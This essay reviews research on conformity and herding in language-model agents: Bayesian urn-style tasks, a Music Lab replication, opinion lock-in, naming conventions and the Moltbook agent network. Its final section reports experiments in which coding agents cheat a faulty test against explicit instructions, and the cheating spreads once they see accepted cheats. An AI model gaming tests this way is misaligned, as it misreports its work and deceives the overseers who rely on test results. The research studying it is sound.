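Researchers can separate motives more easily in language models than in voters. They can write a model's entire input, repeat a case with one detail changed, and measure how much the other agents' choices affect its answer.

### The urn game in three stories

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* reports a test of nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In one story, the model played a clinician deciding whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, which were initially equally likely. Its private signal was a symptom, such as vomiting for appendicitis, that pointed to the correct diagnosis two times out of three. The model also saw the diagnoses of one to three other clinicians, human or AI, who were each right just as often. It then reasoned step by step, chose a diagnosis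 and stated its confidence. Every signal was right 55 percent of the time in a legal story about acquittal or conviction, and 70 percent of the time in an investment story. Each model went through each story's 52 cases three times.

Under Bayes' rule, these signals should move the log-odds by 0.20 at 55 percent accuracy, 0.69 at two-thirds and 0.85 at 70 percent. To find out how far the signals really moved the models, the researchers fitted this equation:

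log-odds of the answer = b + w₁ × private signal + w₂ × human advice + w₃ × AI advice

Each signal enters at the value that Bayes' rule gives it, so an agent that weighs evidence correctly has weights of 1. An agent with a weight of 0.5 counts a signal at half that value. The term b measures any constant bias toward one answer. Human and AI advisers received nearly the same weight in every story, so the table combines them. The last two columns show the weights converted back into accuracies.

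| Story | True accuracy of each signal | Weight on private signal | Weight on each adviser | Private signal treated as if right | Adviser treated as if right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% | 58% |
| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% | 65% |

In most respects the models behaved as the informational theory predicts. When the evidence favoured one answer by a single signal, they chose that answer 94 percent of the time in the medical and legal stories and 85 percent of the time in the investment story. When the margin was larger, they almost always chose it, and they were more confident. People in urn experiments were more reluctant to follow others, but they had to guess how reliable their predecessors were, whereas the prompt gave the models this information.

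When the signals cancelled out exactly, the models followed their private signal 61 percent of the time in the investment story, 54 percent in the medical story and 40 percent in the legal story. The researchers infer from these rates and the weight of 1.55 that models weigh evidence when it is fairly good but show a "normative-like" pull toward the group when very uncertain.

### Is the extra weight social?

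The experiment neither rewarded agreement nor penalized disagreement. The researchers suggest that training could still have taught the models that agreeable answers earn approval. They also raise a simpler possibility, that the models reproduce patterns in human writing. But they did not vary anything that would distinguish either explanation from a misjudgement of the evidence. People can make that mistake without any social motive, as March and Ziegelmeyer's participants did with guesses made by computers.

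Each accuracy was also paired with a different story, so the extra weight could come from the legal story rather than from uncertainty. In ordinary writing, experienced lawyers are presumably right about a case more than 55 percent of the time, so a model that only partly used the figure in its prompt would rely on them too much. Testing all three accuracies in all three stories would show whether the story or the uncertainty explains the extra weight.

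The weights also make a small error look large. A weight of 1.55 in the legal story means that a model treated advisers who are right 55 percent of the time as if they were right 58 percent of the time. In the other stories the models erred by about five points in the opposite direction. They seem to have overrated weak advisers and underrated good ones, a common error in judging probabilities that needs no social motive. Rounding could contribute too. If the weights come from the models' stated confidence, as they appear to, an answer of 60 percent where 55 is correct doubles the weight. None of this explains why the same models slightly underrated their private signal in the legal story. Perhaps "lack of direct evidence" sounds less convincing than an expert's opinion.

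The equal weights for human and AI advisers don't show whether models misjudge evidence or conform for its own sake, because the prompt gave both kinds of adviser the same accuracy, which made equal weights correct. Other experiments leave the model to judge how accurate its sources are. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), three models adopted a wrong answer about equally often whether the prompt attributed it to a teammate, to a tool or to nobody. If the models were conforming to get along with teammates, they should have adopted the teammate's answer more often, though some of the samples were too small to reveal a modest difference. According to its full title, *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that human experts matter more to models than other language models do. Favouring experts is sensible for an agent that is trying to answer correctly and has no better guide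 to accuracy. So far, the extra weight in the legal story looks more like an error about evidence than like conformity for its own sake.

No cascade could occur in these tests because the advisers' answers were scripted, but the results suggest what a chain of such agents would do. The second agent in a chain faces a tie whenever its private signal contradicts the first agent's choice. If it copied the first agent in 60 percent of those ties, as the models did in the legal story, and every later agent followed two matching choices, the chain would end up right about 56 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for an agent working alone.

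### When an agent can check the answer

Outside such games, a model's private evidence is mostly what it already knows. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone and then again after reading that four other models agreed on a different answer. When the four were wrong, the models abandoned 23 percent of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 55 percent on the hard science questions of GPQA, and 71 percent on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts from memory. Within MMLU, they conformed less in subjects they knew better (a correlation of −0.92). An agent that treats others' answers as evidence should show this pattern, because it has more reason to rely on them where its own evidence is weaker.

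The effects of dissent also favour an informational explanation. One peer who gave the correct answer against a wrong majority reduced conformity by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU and 16 on SimpleQA. A peer who broke the unanimity with a different wrong answer made hardly any difference, although either dissenter should make it easier to disagree with the majority. Peers who sounded certain persuaded the models less than peers who just stated an answer.

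In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested whether peers correct a model's mistakes as readily as they cause them. Four small models answered a question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9 percent of their correct answers, compared with 15.6 percent when the peers disagreed with one another. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5 percent of their mistakes, compared with 32.7 percent when the peers disagreed. Qu and colleagues suggest that an answer without an explanation may be enough to make a model doubt its own answer but not to help it solve the problem, and that the questions a model gets wrong are harder.

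Part of the asymmetry comes from the baseline, in which the peers disagreed but three of the six still backed the correct answer and the others each backed a different wrong one. Six correct peers therefore only strengthened the correct answer's lead, while six wrong peers overturned it. A fairer comparison uses only the questions that the models first got wrong. On these, 56.8 percent of answers moved to the peers' answer when all six gave the same wrong one, and 51.5 percent did when all six gave the right one. The peers seem to have influenced the models about as much whether they were right or wrong, as one would expect if the models could not check the peers' answers.

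This makes conformity hard to correct with instructions. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that ask for an immediate answer, and those that clearly helped models keep correct answers also made them reject more corrections. With the strongest prompt, called Reflection, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. Models improved on both measures only when they worked through the question first, and only in subjects such as mathematics, where they could often derive the answer. There they kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. Deriving an answer gives the agent new evidence, while an instruction to stand firm only changes how it weighs the evidence it already has. Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped their smaller models resist wrong peers but also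 made them less likely to accept correct ones.

### Eight markets for the same songs

In all these tests the peers' answers came from a script, whereas in Music Lab, an experiment with people, each person's choices reached those who came later. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online market where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants entered an independent world, where they saw nothing of others' choices. The rest entered one of eight influence worlds, each with its own running count of downloads that started at zero.

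All the worlds offered the same songs to the same kind of audience, so a song's quality could not explain why it succeeded in one world and failed in another. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, once with the songs in a random grid beside their download counts and once with the songs in a list with the most popular at the top. The counts made success more unequal and less predictable, especially in the list, though the best songs rarely did badly.

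In a later experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers showed people the songs' popularity in reverse. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but some of the best songs recovered. Van de Rijt reanalysed several experiments that began with a heavy bias toward worse options in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, and found that the better options gained ground in every one.

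Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated Music Lab with language models. They used 48 newly generated songs, which could not have been in any model's training data, and presented them as titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend to others. Each population ran on one of 13 models. For each model, 1,440 agents worked in an independent world and 720 in each of 16 influence worlds, making 168,480 agents in all. In eight influence worlds, the agents saw the titles in random order with each song's recommendation count (weak influence). In the other eight, the most recommended songs also came first (strong influence).

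### Measuring a runaway market

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each influence world strayed from independent judgment with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(i) ln( p(i) / q(i) )

Here p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in the influence world, and q(i) is its share in the independent world. They first added half a recommendation to every song so that no share was zero. D is zero if the shares are the same in both worlds. If two songs each get half the recommendations in the independent world but split them 80 to 20 in the influence world, D is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19.

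They measured unpredictability as the difference between a song's shares in two influence worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds and all 48 songs. If the same song won 80 percent in all eight worlds, divergence would be 0.19 but unpredictability would be zero, because the counts would have boosted the same song every time. High unpredictability shows that chance early choices affected the outcome.

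All 13 models diverged from their independent choices under both levels of influence. On average, they diverged about nine times as far as people under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Models that reason before answering were only modestly more unpredictable than people, while the others were more than twice as unpredictable. Hashemi and colleagues also compared each song's later share with its share in the independent world and its share among the first 30 agents. The table gives the average correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

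| Population | Match with independent world, weak influence | Match with independent world, strong influence | Match with first 30, weak influence | Match with first 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while the independent choices barely predicted them (0.118). This is consistent with the informational theory's prediction that a small early lead can decide where a group ends up.

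Hashemi and colleagues tested for self-correction using a method van de Rijt had applied to the human data. They split each influence world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked whether the later half agreed better with the independent ranking. Among people, it did in 15 of 16 worlds, and the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, some worlds moved toward the independent ranking and others away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

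This failure matters little for some models. GPT-5 needed little correction because its final shares already correlated at more than 0.8 with its independent choices. The models without reasoning had a lot to correct, but on average they did not do so under strong influence. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that these models might have begun to correct with more than 720 agents.

The limit of four songs per agent probably slowed correction, because a good song with a low count gets no recommendations if nobody opens it. When agents could open 12 songs, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell for all 13 models. Reducing the randomness of the models' answers slightly increased divergence in seven of the eight models without reasoning. In Goeree and colleagues' account, people's occasional deviations let private evidence back in, and more uniform agents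 would deviate less often.

More capable models herded less. Hashemi and colleagues ranked the 13 models by a general index of capability, which correlated with divergence at −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The cause is unclear because the stronger models also tended to be reasoning models, and they differed in size and training. Better models may have less need to follow others on simple tasks, but Hashemi and colleagues warn that harder tasks, incentives and social pressure could cancel this advantage.

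### How far the comparison with people goes

Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results only as a rough benchmark. People listened to music by real bands, downloaded songs for themselves and sampled as many as they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics, made recommendations and always opened four songs. Under weak influence, people also saw a grid rather than a list. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, and ruling them out would require a new experiment in which people do the agents' task.

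Even in the independent world, where there was no social influence, the models' recommendations were far more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were. People strongly preferred songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, whereas most models did not. Some of the apparent human herding in the ordered list may therefore have come from reluctance to scroll, so the gap in herding between models and people is probably larger than it looks.

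The agents' motive is less certain than their behaviour. A reputational cascade is unlikely, because the agents faced no sanction and never met one another. The counts were also relevant evidence, since an agent deciding whether to recommend a song to others has reason to care what others liked. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned popularity in all its reasoning logs, but an agent that simply preferred to agree with others would mention it too. Since the songs had no correct ranking, nobody could calculate how much weight the counts deserved.

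### Whether new evidence would turn them back

In theory, modest public evidence can end even a long informational cascade. None of these experiments released new public evidence after a herd had formed, so nobody has tested this prediction on them. The estimated weights give some idea of what to expect. Suppose n agents have made the same choice, k public reports contradict it, and each report counts as much as one adviser. An agent whose private signal also contradicts the majority will leave it if

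(n − k) × (weight on an adviser) < (weight on private signal)

With the investment weights of 0.71 and 0.85, this requires n − k to be at most 1. One report is enough after two choices, as in the theory, but nine reports are needed after ten choices. With the legal weights, two reports are needed after two choices and ten reports after ten choices. These figures assume that the agents count every follower as fresh evidence. The nine models had good reason to do that, because the prompt described each adviser as accurate independently of the others. The researchers did not test whether the models would discount advisers who had copied. Many people fail to discount copiers, as the Strasbourg students showed, and the persistence of early leads in the music market suggests that models may fail too.

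An engineer can avoid the problem by having a separate program do the inference instead of the language model. In the agents that Jain and Krishnamurthy designed in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024), the model only reads a text and reports a few of its features, and the program applies Bayes' rule to those features and to earlier agents' choices. Jain and Krishnamurthy proved that a sequence of such agents is certain to end in an informational cascade, even if each agent passes its evidence to a limited number of successors. In one demonstration, agents whose readings were right 80 percent of the time had to decide whether a user was spreading hate speech. Both runs shown ended in cascades, one on the wrong verdict. These agents herd because their designers gave them the reasoning that the theory assumes, so the proof doesn't show how a language model reasons unaided. That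 reasoning should also make their cascades as fragile as those in the theory, since the program treats followers' choices as adding no evidence.

Experimenters need to test directly whether ordinary language-model agents treat others' choices as evidence. Halfway through a music market, an experimenter could show the agents how the songs had ranked in the independent world. If later recommendations moved toward that ranking, the agents had been using the counts as evidence, and the size of the shift would show how firmly they had held to the herd's choices. Telling agents to rely on evidence is unlikely to work as well. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, an instruction to put the evidence first did not stop models from adopting a teammate's mistake.

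## Language-model groups that lock in to a majority

In the music market, agents could read lyrics as well as see how many other agents had recommended each song. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents only one another's opinions. They formed groups of 50 agents running on the same model and assigned each agent one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, they picked an agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other 49 agents' opinions under made-up names, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt contained no arguments, rewards or penalties. It also left out the agent's own current opinion, which the agent could not remember from earlier steps.

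The researchers measured how nine models responded to such lists on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, but a few were harmless, such as tea or coffee. If a model could reason before answering, the researchers turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum.

### One rule for nine models

Let m be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second, so that m runs from −1 to 1. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the same rule:

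P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The parameter β measures the pull of the majority. Agents choose at random when β is zero and nearly always join the bigger side when it is large. The parameter h is the model's own leaning. An agent with h = 0.1 responds to an evenly split group as an unbiased agent would respond to a 55–45 split in favour of the first opinion.

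Physicists use this rule for magnets, in which each atom tends to align both with the other atoms and with an outside field. Goeree and colleagues fitted the same curve to people's guesses about the urn, but used the evidence as the input instead of the majority's lead.

### When a group can stay on the side it does not favour

Count an answer as 1 if it supports the first opinion and −1 if it supports the second. An agent's average answer is then 2P(m) − 1, or tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stays where it is, on average, if this equals the present balance:

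m = tanh[β(m + h)]

This is the threshold model's condition S = F(S), written for the balance of opinion instead of the share who have acted.

If β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time, and the equation has solutions at about 0.97, −0.20 and −0.93. The outer two are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point. If more than about 60 percent of a large group starts by supporting the second opinion, support for it grows to about 96 percent, even though every agent leans toward the first.

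A strong enough leaning prevents this. At any solution, the right-hand side of the equation has a slope of β(1 − m²), and the solution is stable if the slope is below 1. As h increases, the unfavoured stable state moves toward the tipping point and merges with it when the slope reaches 1, which means that m² = 1 − 1/β. Substituting this into the equation gives the largest leaning at which a group can stay on the side its members do not favour:

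h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here arctanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is 1 or less, the group always returns to the favoured side.

| Pull of the majority (β) | Largest leaning (h) that allows lock-in | How often an agent with that leaning picks its favoured side in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
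| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

An agent can thus show a clear preference for one opinion when the others are divided, yet keep supporting the opposite opinion when nearly all the others support it. In a finite group, a run of chance answers would eventually end the lock-in, but this could take a very long time.

Lock-in was possible for more than 60 percent of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 percent with GPT-5 mini. One of Gemma's pairs was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Evenly split groups always moved to self-identification. Groups that began with 70 percent of agents on biological sex went either way, and nearly all of those that began with 90 percent stayed there. But Gemma's groups always ended up on renewable energy, however many agents started out supporting fossil fuels. Llama 3.1 8B did not lock in on the gender pair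 either.

De Marzo and colleagues then tested the formula on 20 random pairs per model, starting each group with 95 percent of its agents on the unfavoured side. The formula separated the pairs where the group stayed on that side from those where it returned to the favoured one. They call a group that stays "misaligned", meaning only that it has settled against its own leaning, as when a group that leans toward tea settles on coffee.

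### Thirty-five agents that would not move

Agents that never change their opinion can lock a group in to a view it didn't start with. De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents that supported gender self-identification and added 35 that always gave the opposite opinion. The group changed sides and did not change back when the 35 left. In a similar test on renewable and non-renewable energy, with 225 fixed agents, the group returned to its original opinion as soon as the fixed agents left.

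Fixed agents change the balance that the other agents see. With z fixed agents per ordinary agent, all supporting the second opinion, the visible balance is (m − z)/(1 + z) instead of m. When β is 2 and h is 0.1, about 15 fixed agents can move a group of 50 off its favoured opinion, and about 6 supporting that opinion can bring it back. Some of the real pairs needed even fewer, less than a tenth of the group.

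The researchers also varied the number of fixed agents gradually, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back. With the same fixed agents present, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which it had held before. This difference can also appear if an experimenter changes the number of fixed agents before the group has settled, so the group that kept its new opinion after the 35 fixed agents left is stronger evidence of hysteresis.

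### Hysteresis without a hidden want

These results resemble preference falsification, but the agents had nothing to lose by dissenting. They lean toward one opinion, express the other, and continue to do so after the agents that pushed them have left, much as Kuran's citizens keep to a new public opinion after the old penalties return. The agents could not build up a reputation, because they received new names at every step, and they could not remember ever having answered differently.

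The leaning h describes how a model answers when the others are divided, and it isn't evidence of a hidden preference either. A model whose answer changes with the list may have no settled preference to hide. De Marzo and colleagues did not test for hidden preferences by varying who would see the answers.

Hysteresis therefore shows that agents respond steeply to the majority, but not why they do. Identical agents that answer partly at random can produce the same curve without the different thresholds that Kuran's citizens need, because some will happen to move before others.

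### Conventions and committed minorities

Groups can also lock in because agents are rewarded for matching. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had agents play a naming game in pairs. Each agent picked a name from a list of letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered their last five games, but the prompt didn't tell them that they belonged to a larger group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds per agent.

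Some names won more often than others, even when no agent preferred them at the start. Llama 3.1 70B had no significant preference between Q and M before playing, yet all 40 of its groups settled on M. The bias came from how agents reacted to earlier rounds. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85 percent of cases. When it had played Q first and then M, again failing both times, it chose Q next in only 45 percent. Testing single agents before they played would not have revealed this bias.

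Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority of agents that always used the other name. The number needed to overturn a convention depended on the model and on which name the group had been using.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn the weaker name | Committed agents needed to overturn the stronger name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
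| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name without any pressure to switch, but Llama 2 agents gave up the stronger name only when dissenters made up two-thirds of the group.

The number of agents that tipped a group therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many could tip it back. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in groups running on a small DeepSeek model, where a committed 3 percent of agents could replace one word with another but reversing the change took more than 63 percent. They also found that moving a group to a third word first sometimes made an otherwise impossible change possible, although fewer than one in ten routes through a single intermediate word required fewer committed agents in total than the direct route.

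These agents were coordinating, like colleagues who buy the same software so they can exchange files. Evidence that another letter was better in some way would not help an agent whose partners still used the old letter.

### How many others, and who sees whom

In Asch-type experiments, people's conformity levels off once three or four others agree. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested 12 image-reading models on simple tasks, such as matching a colour, that the models always got right when alone. When the researchers added wrong answers from up to ten other participants, most models conformed more with each one, and some ended up almost always wrong. In a few larger models, conformity levelled off as it does in people. Conformity fell markedly when a fifth of the others answered correctly and almost disappeared when half did.

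An earlier paper by De Marzo, Castellano and García reported that models stop reaching consensus above a critical group size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reanalyses that result and traces it to the step in which a model estimates from a long list of opinions which side leads. If this estimate weakens as the list grows, β falls below 1 and consensus disappears. In the newer experiments, β held steady or rose slightly for three models as groups grew from 20 to 500, while the models' leanings tended to weaken, so large groups were at least as likely to lock in as small ones.

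This may also explain why De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more, whereas in the music market more capable models herded less. A model that is better at reading a list will follow it more closely when the prompt contains nothing else, but when the prompt includes lyrics, the model can use its ability to judge them.

Agents often see the answers of only some other agents. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge whether claims checked by the website Snopes were true. In most conditions, a formula combined each agent's answer with its neighbours' answers, so the researchers imposed part of the conformity. In the more informative condition, there was no formula and agents read their neighbours' reports. GPT-4o agents that saw two neighbours took an average of 6.9 rounds to agree and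 were right 71 percent of the time, while those that saw all six took 5.0 rounds and were right 76 percent of the time. More connections helped on average, but in the conditions that used the formula, they also produced more cases in which the group was confidently wrong.

The choice of model can affect a group's opinions more than the network that determines which agents interact. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) describes groups in which 30 percent of agents began with a positive opinion and 70 percent with a negative one. When Llama agents interacted mostly with agents from the other side, many of them moved toward the minority's opinion. Gemma agents hardly changed their opinions under any network arrangement.

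### Evidence, pressure or a pattern to continue

A list of other agents' opinions could influence a model in three ways. The model might treat the opinions as evidence, respond to them as a person responds to social pressure, or continue a pattern in the text. The third is possible because a language model learns by predicting text, and after 45 lines ending in the same phrase, that phrase is a likely continuation.

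Bellina and colleagues tested for social pressure by telling models either that other participants would see their answer or that nobody else would. Most models conformed significantly more when told that others would see it. The evidence about the colour was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Bito and colleagues likewise concluded from models' votes on fruit that models show normative conformity. Neither result shows that models care about approval, because a model trained on text about human conformity might reproduce it when a prompt describes a similar situation.

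At least one model seems able to do this. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), models that took an Asch-type test without being told what it was showed conformity statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the prompt named the experiment, two Llama models still ignored the majority, but gpt-oss-120B began to conform. It had evidently learned how people behave in Asch's experiment and acted accordingly.

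Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, removed the other agents. Six small open-weight models answered a question, saw the same wrong answer asserted in six lines, and answered again. The table shows how often they abandoned a correct answer.

| What the model saw before answering again | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
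| The same answer from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named, conversational peers | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Bare assertions swayed the models more than assertions from numbered persons. If conformity had been the main cause, removing the speakers should have made the models much less likely to change their answers. An expert panel or a retrieved reference swayed them more than a bare assertion, and in a related test, attributing the answer to a random string swayed them much less than attributing it to a person or a database. This sensitivity to signs of reliability suggests that the models treated the text partly as evidence.

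But repeating one line could persuade the models more than adding new speakers, which makes little sense if they were counting independent witnesses. When Hu and Qu had the lines assert an option that did not exist, the models abandoned only 15.2 percent of their correct answers. This doesn't rule out copying, because the procedure appears to have counted only the options on offer, so it would have missed a model's inclination to repeat the nonexistent one. Rewording each line made almost no difference, which is evidence against word-for-word copying.

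No such test exists for the groups that locked in. De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of their prompt and found the S-shaped curve with all of them, although β and h shifted enough that the wording could determine whether a particular pair locked in. But every version attributed the opinions to other AI assistants or to participants in a discussion. An experimenter could list the opinions without speakers, tell the agent that a coin toss had assigned them, or promise that nobody would see its answer. If agents still followed the majority when all three changes were made together, the most likely explanation would be that they were continuing a pattern.

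### A network of deployed agents

All these groups existed only for an experiment. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is used by agents that also work elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a site much like Reddit, with topic-based communities, votes, and a reputation score called karma. Moltbook therefore has the observers, visible approval and traceable acts that a reputational cascade requires.

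Agents that ignore approval cannot take part in a cascade that depends on it. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared each agent's posts with the ones it wrote next. If votes influenced agents, their later posts should have resembled their popular posts more than their unpopular ones. This difference was no larger than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it either, and no group of agents stayed influential for long.

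In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a month of activity by 148,000 agents and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards, converge on each community's norms and enforce them. Both conclusions could be right if agents adopt a community's format, or post more after receiving upvotes, without changing what they write about. Li and colleagues measured similarity of meaning and wording, so they could have missed a change in how often agents posted. They could also have missed a change of opinion, since posts for and against a proposal may use much the same words.

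Moltbook can show whether agents with different owners and instructions come to behave alike outside the laboratory, but it is much less useful for finding out why. Agents in one community may resemble one another because they influenced each other, because similar agents joined it, or because their owners gave them similar instructions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses more than 4 million posts, also notes that it is still unclear whether all the accounts belong to agents and how far people are involved. The site's operators could settle part of the question by giving some posts an extra upvote at random and comparing what their authors do next.

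## Rule-breaking that spreads among agents: evidence, permission or a hidden want

The groups that locked in to a majority were choosing between opinions or letters, with no instructions about which to pick. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents an explicit rule and tested whether they would break it after seeing others do so. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models, plus a smaller test on two open models. About four in five of the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

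Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests before submitting its code. One test checked for a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions told agents not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent broke the rule to pass the faulty test. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

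### One cheat is usually enough

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that worked for three rounds. Each team shared a record of the code its members had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it failed. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

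This comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the cheats in these teams arose on their own, and a problem that tempted one agent to cheat would probably have tempted its teammates anyway. Vaid avoided this problem in a later experiment by planting the records. One accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Showing three cheats raised the rates to 100, 94 and 68 percent respectively, so most of the effect came from the first.

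Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and the ranking of models may depend on the task. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open models to cheat and found that the cheating spread to stronger closed ones. Vaid reports that in Hu and Ghahremani's study, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

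Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' latest code without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after it started cheating to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Each agent's neighbours saw its code in turn, so this was a real cascade.

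Cheating reached 34 percent of agents in networks with random links and 26 percent in clustered ones, though the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, random links instead weakened the spread of an unpopular norm. Agents that need to see only one example before copying it depend less on a cluster of close neighbours.

### Four readings of the same behaviour

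An agent that sees an accepted cheat might learn a way to pass the test, or that the system accepts such code. It might also conclude that cheating is less likely to be punished than it had thought. Or it might already have been inclined to cheat and taken the teammate's example as a sign that it was safe. The table compares these readings with Vaid's main results. "Yes" means the reading predicts the result, "no" means it cannot explain the result by itself, and "perhaps" means the answer depends on something Vaid did not test.

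| Result | Learning a method | Learning what the system accepts | Fearing a sanction less | Revealing a prior want |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With no cheat in view, 30 of 68 agents cheat after one sentence about acceptance, against 4 of 68 without it | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| 54 of 84 cheat after seeing a cheat with no label and no sentence about acceptance | Yes | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
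| 59 of 172 cheat after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had almost always rejected | Yes | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| A line reversing the acceptance and reporting a penalty cuts cheating from 96% to 68% | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| A warning from an honest teammate cuts cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 | No | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| An endorsement from the cheater leaves cheating at 53 of 84 | Yes | Yes | No, if teammates impose the sanction | No, if agents hide the want from teammates |

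The sentence about acceptance said only that the system would label a submission accepted if it passed the visible tests. The 30 agents that cheated after reading it had seen no other agent's code, so they did not need to learn a method from others. The comparison is slightly imperfect because these agents worked alone, while the 68 agents without the sentence were in teams with an empty record. But agents that worked alone without the sentence had cheated about as rarely as those 68, so the sentence probably made the difference.

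Seeing a method for cheating also matters. When Vaid removed both the labels and the sentence, most agents that saw a cheat still copied the approach. They could run the tests themselves, so they didn't need a label to discover that it worked. When an accepted cheat appeared in the record as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 84 of 84 when the same cheat appeared as a teammate's. So most of what looks like social influence here would also occur in an agent reading its own history.

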